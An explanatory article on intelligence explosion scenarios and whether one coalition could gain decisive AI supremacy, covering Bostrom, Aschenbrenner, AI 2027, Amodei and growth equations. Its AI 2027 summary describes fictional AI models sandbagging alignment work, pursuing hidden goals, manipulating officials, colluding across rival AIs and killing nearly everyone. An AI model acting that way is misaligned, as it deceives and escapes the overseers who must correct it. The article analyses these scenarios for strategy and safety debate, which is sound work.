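# Intelligence explosion scenarios and the prospect of decisive AI supremacy for one coalition

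## What the scenarios claim and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in artificial intelligence (AI) capability, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Writers on strategy have since claimed that whichever country or alliance is ahead when the explosion begins could gain a military or economic lead that its rivals can never reverse.

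Suppose two countries build AI at the same pace, and one is six months ahead. While people do the research, this lead matters little, because the other country has the same systems six months later. Then the leader's AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves. Thousands of copies work day and night, and research goes ten times as fast as before (an illustrative figure). By the time the rival automates its own research six months later, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. It can use the resulting systems to develop weapons, break into the rival's networks, or speed up research further. Authors disagree about whether the leader would then have won, and about whether events could get that far.

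### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a slightly higher threshold, the level of the most competent humans. The threshold matters for claims about when AGI arrives. They report that many people now expect it within a decade, while a few maintain that it is already here. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

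Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, in a repeating loop. The loop can run through a program that rewrites its own code, a company whose engineers use one generation of AI to build the next, or hardware, if AI helps to design and manufacture chips. An intelligence explosion happens if the loop is strong enough to make capability grow very fast. Some authors keep the term for growth without limit in a finite time, which is a much stronger claim. The loop may also be weak, so that AI helps with research but progress stays roughly as fast as it was, because each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

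Developers can improve a model in two broad ways. They can use more compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, or they can raise algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The difference matters for the scenarios because better algorithms are software, which an automated researcher could in principle find and apply within days, whereas adding compute requires building factories and power stations.

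Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a country can lose years of expensive work to a single theft. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A lead is the time by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. A side is often a coalition, meaning a state and the allies that share its AI supply chain and aims. In most scenarios, the coalition is the United States and other democracies.

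### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made an early case for the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most authors date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations).

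Good's forecast failed, but his argument did not depend on the date. He gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the steps would be large or quick. If every improvement took twice as long to find as the last, the machines would keep getting better without an intelligence explosion. Determining how the returns to research behave requires mathematics and measurement, because Good's definition cannot settle it.

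In Good's argument, the loop starts only once a machine beats people at every intellectual task. The scenarios of the 2020s need only AI that can do most of the work of AI research, which is a narrower skill and might arrive well before the rest. They also add a second builder, some months behind the first, which raises the question of whether one could gain supremacy over the other. Good's paper considers only humanity and the machine.

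### Bostrom's definition, and why speed favours one winner

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what could happen when more than one project is building AI. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction. A state that could ruin every other state, but would itself be ruined in the exchange, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

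In Bostrom's account, whether anyone gains a decisive advantage depends on how long the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence lasts compared with the time separating competitors. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. To gauge the time between competitors, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union raced, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The second country succeeded between one and sixty months after the first. A takeoff of a few days is shorter than any of those gaps, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one began, while a takeoff of several decades is far longer than any of them, so several projects would go through it at the same time.

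The moderate case is most like the example of the two countries, and Bostrom worked it through with the same six-month lead. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the AI does more to improve itself than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month twelve. The follower, which started in month six, reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. Both projects were in takeoff at the same time, but for three months the leader has a superintelligence while the follower still depends mainly on human effort. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap opens when the one in front passes the top and starts down the other side.

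A lead can be measured in time or in capability. In the cyclist case, the leader stays six months ahead throughout, but the gap in capability grows. If the capability of the best models, by some measure, doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's models about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A claim that the leader pulls away may therefore mean only that capability is growing faster. Showing that the follower also falls further behind in time requires further assumptions, for instance that the leader can keep its methods secret or cut off the follower's supply of chips.

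Early critics objected to the speed these scenarios assume. In a discussion of Bostrom's book under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. This second point has less force against scenarios in which the leader is a coalition of rich states, because such a coalition starts with a large share of the world's output and armed forces and needs a far smaller multiple to overtake everyone else.

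In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that AI could give one group a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. On the opposing view, as he described it, growth is continuous, many projects share in it through trade and theft, and coalitions form to counterbalance whoever is in front. Kokotajlo replied that a great power thirty years ahead of the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution could have taken it over. If AI brings a similar transformation at ten to a hundred times the pace, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He acknowledged that no power did get thirty years ahead, so his figures are best taken as an illustration of how large a lead would have to be, and they leave open whether anyone could obtain it. Within months he found what he called an important flaw in one of the post's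 key arguments, and he offered a repaired version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

A state or group with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years or been in a position to get one, but it did not try to rule the world. He gives several reasons why human organisations might hold back, including aversion to risk, the difficulty of keeping conspirators together, and the enormous harm that conquest by nuclear war would cause. He expects great technological superiority to weaken the last reason, since a state that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would be much more tempted to take over.

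### Supremacy short of domination

Many people who write about winning the AI race mean something weaker than Bostrom's definition, so their claims need less evidence.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the strongest version of the claim the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the first actor to build superintelligence could quickly neutralise its opponents' defences, including nuclear deterrents, with little loss to itself, and then keep its position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner comes close to this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he writes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

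Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a lower goal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", enough strength that autocracies cannot conquer, undermine or sabotage them. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy the "entente". A coalition could have this superiority while its rivals kept their governments, their territory and an effective nuclear deterrent. Amodei hopes the democracies could then turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", which he presents as a possibility.

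A lead of 12 to 24 months is weaker still, and different in kind, because it measures the gap between two sides' models. Drawing conclusions about armies or economies from it requires showing what two years of AI progress makes possible, which might be very little when progress is slow. In ordinary use, "supremacy" covers all of these outcomes, so an argument that establishes a lead of a year or two can be mistaken for one that establishes domination.

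### The five links

To get from automated research to supremacy for one coalition, five things have to be true.

1. AI research must accelerate once AI does most of it.
2. The leader's margin over its rivals must survive the acceleration, or grow.
3. The margin must convert into military or economic power.
4. The rivals must fail to stop the leader before its advantage is complete.
5. The winning side must control what it has built.

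Each of these claims can hold while another fails. If one country stole another's model weights, research could accelerate enormously in both, leaving two superintelligent powers facing each other. *The polarity problem* argues that a single winner is likely if the first system gains power quickly relative to the lag before the next one appears. A wide lead might also be hard to turn into supremacy. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent adversary. A frightened rival might also attack the leader's data centres while the leader is still turning its lead into supremacy.

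Control differs from the other steps because its failure does not restore the balance between states. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine assumes that the operators of a superintelligence will be technically able to keep it under their control. This is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. People who think the problem is unsolved can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion. For example, If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* argues that it makes no difference whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" build superintelligence, since everyone dies either way. Control is also a political problem, because even if a coalition wins, its citizens can lose power to the officials or executives who command the systems.

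Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, which differ in which of the five links they accept. Believers in dominance accept all five. Believers in what the paper calls the extinction doctrine largely agree with them about the pace and power of AI but deny that anyone will stay in control. A looser third group expects AI to replace people in a large share of their work without overturning the economic and military order. Its members typically doubt that AI progress will accelerate, and even those who expect very extensive automation reject the claim that AI will produce overwhelming military power.

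The five links can fail separately, but they are not statistically independent, so one cannot just estimate a probability for each and multiply. A sharper acceleration makes a given lead more valuable, but it also gives rivals a stronger reason to sabotage the leader while they can. A narrow lead can undermine control because, as Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), competitors trying to be first may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to go faster. A comfortable lead would give the coalition ahead time to work on safety, but every month spent that way shrinks the lead.

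## The main scenarios and how each one unfolds

Most of the scenarios and numbers in the debate about AI supremacy come from a few texts published between June 2024 and May 2026. They usually set the United States against China and predict that AI will speed up its own development within a few years. They differ on how long a lead has to be, what the leader does with it, and whether people are still in charge at the end.

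### Aschenbrenner's race to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In it, he makes a forecast about AGI and urges the American government to treat it as a matter of national security. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI at about the same time, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

Aschenbrenner's scenario begins around 2027, when AI systems become able to do the work of an AI researcher. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies, which make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligences then work on the rest of science, and he expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a twentieth-century army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to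 stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Once AI solves robotics, robot factories multiply and the economy may grow by tens of per cent a year, so the leading country can also outproduce its rivals.

Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. The comparison holds only if superintelligence fits a century of progress into a decade, so that a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress. If superintelligence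 only doubled the pace, the same lead would equal four to six years, far less than the United States had over Iraq.

In a fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of months might be decisive, because AI could go from roughly human-level to well beyond it in that time. The leader might then shut down the other side's forces by hacking, or threaten every opposing official with small drones, even before deploying superintelligence widely. He also expects superintelligence to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to disarm a nuclear power.

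Aschenbrenner thinks the democracies could still lose, because China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. He expects electricity to be the main limit on the largest computing clusters, and in the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American laboratories' better algorithms might soon give them as much of an advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that the laboratories' security was too weak to keep those algorithms secret. China might also steal the weights of the first automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. It could even reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions.

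Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be about two years ahead, partly for safety. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, while a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful, because either side could break it with a secret crash programme and gain a decisive advantage.

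Under Aschenbrenner's own proposal, the United States would offer a deal later, once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who may have the technology. Aschenbrenner admits that each side has a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before then. He hopes the offer would prevent an attack, but China would have to trust a promise from a state that would soon be able to disarm it.

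In a forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one reader graded eight of the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence of mid-2026. Three were on track, and four were open or too early to grade. The one clear miss was his expectation that open-source models would fade. This weakens his account of the race, since a rival that can download strong models for free can stay fairly close without stealing anything.

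### OpenBrain against DeepCent

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario told month by month, with figures for compute, research speed and the size of the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

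The group says the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. It has a tie to the industry through its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, who also helps manage an AI venture fund. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the fund invested early in Anthropic.

The two main players are a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes growth in compute, which they credit with about half of all AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold.

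Research still runs into diminishing returns when the multiplier is high. If human researchers would have reached the limits of a method in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 reaches them in 18 to 37 days.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Steals Agent-2 in February |
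| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Still adapting the stolen model |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | No figure |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its leaders start to merge the country's AI companies into one national effort and build a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. They also plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, but they expect only one chance, so they wait for a better model than Agent-1. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2. They copy the three-terabyte file in fragments from about 25 servers, taking about 4% from each, in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

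The theft keeps China in the race, but still behind the United States. Agent-3, which arrives in March, can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineers, and much faster. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other parts of research hold it back and each extra coder adds less than the one before. By August the American speedup has reached 25 times. DeepCent has the stolen model and a spy's description of Agent-3, but China has only 10% of the world's compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together.

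The American lead therefore represents more progress even as it shrinks in months. In mid-2026, with a multiplier of 1.5, a six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In August 2027, with a multiplier of 25, a two-month lead equals more than four years. Officials in the story begin to ask whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack.

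America's allies play almost no part in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so it tells Britain nothing about the models it keeps for itself. In August 2027 the other Five Eyes countries, America's closest intelligence partners, get limited access to Agent-3. By October European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI. Aschenbrenner hopes for a coalition of democracies, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the American government and one company to act more or less alone.

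Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. But its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check it, and Agent-4 has developed goals that the company did not intend. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging its work on those tasks.

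The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. The committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings at that point.

### Two endings, six votes to four

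In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears both regime change and misaligned AI, so he offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses because he believes he is winning.

Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to officials, generals and members of Congress. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace and are replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1. It has inherited the goals of the two misaligned systems,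 though both governments believe it will look after their people. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones.

The United States has the better AI, more compute and faster research throughout this ending, but it still loses because it does not control the AI it has built. Its lead is also too short to allow the pause that might have saved it, as Aschenbrenner had warned would happen with a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner thinks neither side could safely accept a treaty, whereas in *AI 2027* refusing China's offer of one leads to disaster.

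In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read in English. Progress slows a lot, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. By December 2027 the lead is gone and the two countries have AI of similar capability.

The United States regains its lead by concentrating its compute. The president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the five next-largest American AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By this time AI does all the research on both sides, so talented human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. In February 2028 the American model reaches a multiplier of 200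 and the Chinese one 150, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%.

Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want, arrives in April. DeepCent had rushed its alignment method to keep up, and the method failed. In July its model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs draft a public treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they ask for but conceals a bargain that favours the Americans. Around 2030, AI helps pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup. Countries then join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

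This is close to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The United States reaches it with research only a third faster than China's, and with a great deal of luck. Its researchers solve alignment within months, China's researchers fail to, and China's AI turns on the Chinese government. *AI 2027* calls the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. It also leaves open who rules afterwards. A committee of 10 to 20 officials and executives commands the superintelligence and might return power to elected bodies or keep it indefinitely.

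### How the forecast has held up

The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence about the date than the group had. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the story shows roughly the most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought that the advance from AI that mostly does a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything might be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that any one detailed story is unlikely.

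In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they did not want compute to count for so much. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

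OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% that Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than they had expected, and this shortfall matters most for an intelligence explosion. They had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was roughly what they had originally estimated for the start.

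They also found a closer race within the United States than they had expected, estimating by early 2026 that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. With the smaller gap, a company that paused for safety would lose its lead over its American rivals within weeks, whatever China did. Steven Veld explored such a race for the AI Futures Project in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), in which two American rivals start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain.

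At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. Kokotajlo's own median date for fully automated coding at the time was later, in 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year after that. Lifland's median date was in the early 2030s, and he expected superintelligence to take about two more years.

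The grade is good evidence about trends in revenue, compute and benchmark scores, but it provides little evidence about the explosion itself, because AI-driven research doesn't start to change those trends until 2027 in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast mainly extrapolates existing trends up to the end of 2026, and that everything after that is much less certain.

### The entente

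Amodei published his plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, six months before the OpenBrain story appeared. He wants democracies to have military superiority and also to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent abuses inside the autocracies.

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes a plan in which an informal coalition of democracies works closely with private AI companies to gain a clear advantage. The coalition controls the supply chain, scales up quickly, and denies authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. It then offers those states a share of AI's benefits if they stop competing, and uses AI to counter their censorship. Like Aschenbrenner's deal, the bargain depends on the authoritarian states concluding that they cannot win.

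Amodei's own company would be one of the private partners, so he is recommending a strategy in which firms like his become instruments of state power. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American national security, regardless of its ethics. A writer in Current Affairs objects that it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei himself wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

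### Two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a position paper that adds numbers and a date to the argument. It describes two possible worlds, one in which Washington follows Anthropic's advice and one in which it does not. Anthropic asks for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and help selling American AI abroad. It has a commercial interest in all three, since the first two would hold back its Chinese competitors and the third would enlarge its market.

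Both worlds start from the situation in 2026. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thinks Chinese companies would be much further behind without smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. It says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close those routes now, but does not show how it arrived at this range. It reasons that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this process will speed up as AI does more of the research.

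In the first scenario, Washington acts, and by 2028 America's lead over China in AI is 12 to 24 months and growing. When an American company releases a much stronger model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for advanced AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks. Most countries buy American AI, and China's AI firms sell to only a few autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, which widens it. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance, and Anthropic expects the American lead to deter aggression.

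In the second world, Washington leaves the routes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028. Beijing makes up for slightly weaker AI by adopting it faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Cheap Chinese models in Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer markets, which gives Beijing influence there. In an introduction to the paper, Anthropic warns that Chinese firms might even overtake America, but in the scenario they stay slightly behind, with a gap much like the one Anthropic saw in 2026.

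Anthropic divides the AI contest into four fronts. Intelligence, which Anthropic ranks first, is about who builds the most capable models. Domestic adoption is how well a country puts AI to work in its economy and government. Global distribution is about whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on. Resilience is whether a country stays politically stable during economic upheaval. China could offset weaker models by doing better on adoption and distribution.

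Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest. This fits awkwardly with its first scenario, in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other. A lead that kept compounding this way would eventually decide the contest. If it did not compound, China would reach the American level of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, and the lead would matter only for what the democracies had done with it by then.

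A lead of 12 to 24 months is about what Aschenbrenner thinks could bring complete military dominance. In Anthropic's paper, such a lead only deters rivals and improves the democracies' bargaining position, and the Chinese government survives with its armed forces intact. The difference comes mostly from what each text assumes about the years after the AI arrives. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence invents decades' worth of new weapons in that time, while Anthropic describes improvements to existing capabilities, such as cyber operations and drone swarms.

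Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing, and that a large American lead would make safety talks with China more productive. But neither of its scenarios includes an AI system that escapes control, an attack on a data centre or a war over Taiwan. Aschenbrenner fears these dangers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues either build their story around them or have their characters plan for them.

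### The scenarios side by side

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American government, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The paper describes several possible outcomes, and victory for a coalition is only one of them. It offers these futures as illustrations and does not forecast any one of them. Comparing several outcomes makes it easier to notice what a single scenario assumes. For instance, both endings of *AI 2027* reach superintelligence by April 2028, and both of Anthropic's worlds assume that AI has transformed the economy by that year. Neither text includes a future in which progress stalls and the lead hardly matters.

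| Scenario | Date | Length of lead | Who wins | How the winner gains power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Two years if possible; months might be decisive | A coalition of democracies under American leadership, if it keeps its secrets | Automated research produces new weapons and robot factories | The United States offers its rivals a deal they cannot refuse |
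| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | A clear advantage, with no figure in months | A coalition of democracies | Control of the chip supply chain, rapid scaling, and a share of the benefits for those who cooperate | Autocracies stop competing |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | April 2025 | Two to three months | Misaligned AI | Governments on both sides come to trust and depend on AI | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
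| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | Two months, lost by December 2027 and then regained | The United States, or the committee that commands its AI | Half the world's AI compute, and a secret bargain with China's AI | A world government under American control |
| Anthropic, first world | May 2026 | 12 to 24 months and growing | The United States and its allies | Export controls, wide adoption and AI exports | Democracies write the rules, and the contest continues |
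| Anthropic, second world | May 2026 | A few months | Nobody outright; China gains ground | China gets round the controls and adopts AI faster | Authoritarian states help to write the rules, and the contest continues |

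## How AI research could speed itself up, and how strongly it does so now

Every scenario in the previous section depends on AI research speeding up once AI does most of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated the speedup at each stage of *AI 2027*, but relied largely on their own judgement. Economists treat AI research like any other industry that produces ideas. On this approach, research keeps accelerating only if the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

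### Jones's equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, since people working at the same time often pursue the same idea. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. β (beta), which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

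Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology advances. If β is 0.5, it halves each time technology becomes four times better. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence of this in industries from farming to semiconductors. Jones suggested that technology had nonetheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population, which supplied the researchers, to grow exponentially too.

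### When software does the research

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard way to put this into Jones's equation. Let A now mean algorithmic efficiency, and let C be the compute available for research. If AI does all the work, the amount of research labour is L = CA, because doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting CA for L gives:

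dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Compute grows slowly compared with software in these scenarios, so the model holds C fixed and combines δC^λ into one constant, k. Writing r for 1 + λ − β leaves a simple equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, and if r is above 1, it keeps rising. r exceeds 1 only when λ, the gain from extra researchers, is larger than β, the loss from harder ideas.

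The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use it for the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and theirs is 1.2. Both versions exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not directly comparable.

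Small differences in r have very large effects. The three cases below all start with A at 1 and k at 1 per year, so they begin with the same growth rate.

| Years elapsed | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |

With r at 1.2, A reaches infinity at the end of year five. After one year, though, the three cases are still so close that the usual errors in measuring real AI progress would make them hard to tell apart.

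Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use the equation expect it to stop applying before year five, and claim only that it describes part of the path better than an exponential would. He also points out that the model covers growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. This omission may understate what AI could do, since real systems could become both cheaper and smarter. Other assumptions favor faster growth, namely that AI already does all the research and needs only chips to run on.

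### How long each cycle of research takes

The prediction of infinite growth depends on using the power A^r to relate the level of AI to its rate of improvement, and other relationships are possible. With r at 1.2, as in the example above, the first doubling of A takes just under eight months and every later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

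Ord compares this with the case where dA/dt equals A log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes a little more productive as the total grows, because they can use one another's results. The growth rate still rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a year and the hundredth about a hundredth, and these times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so A never reaches infinity.

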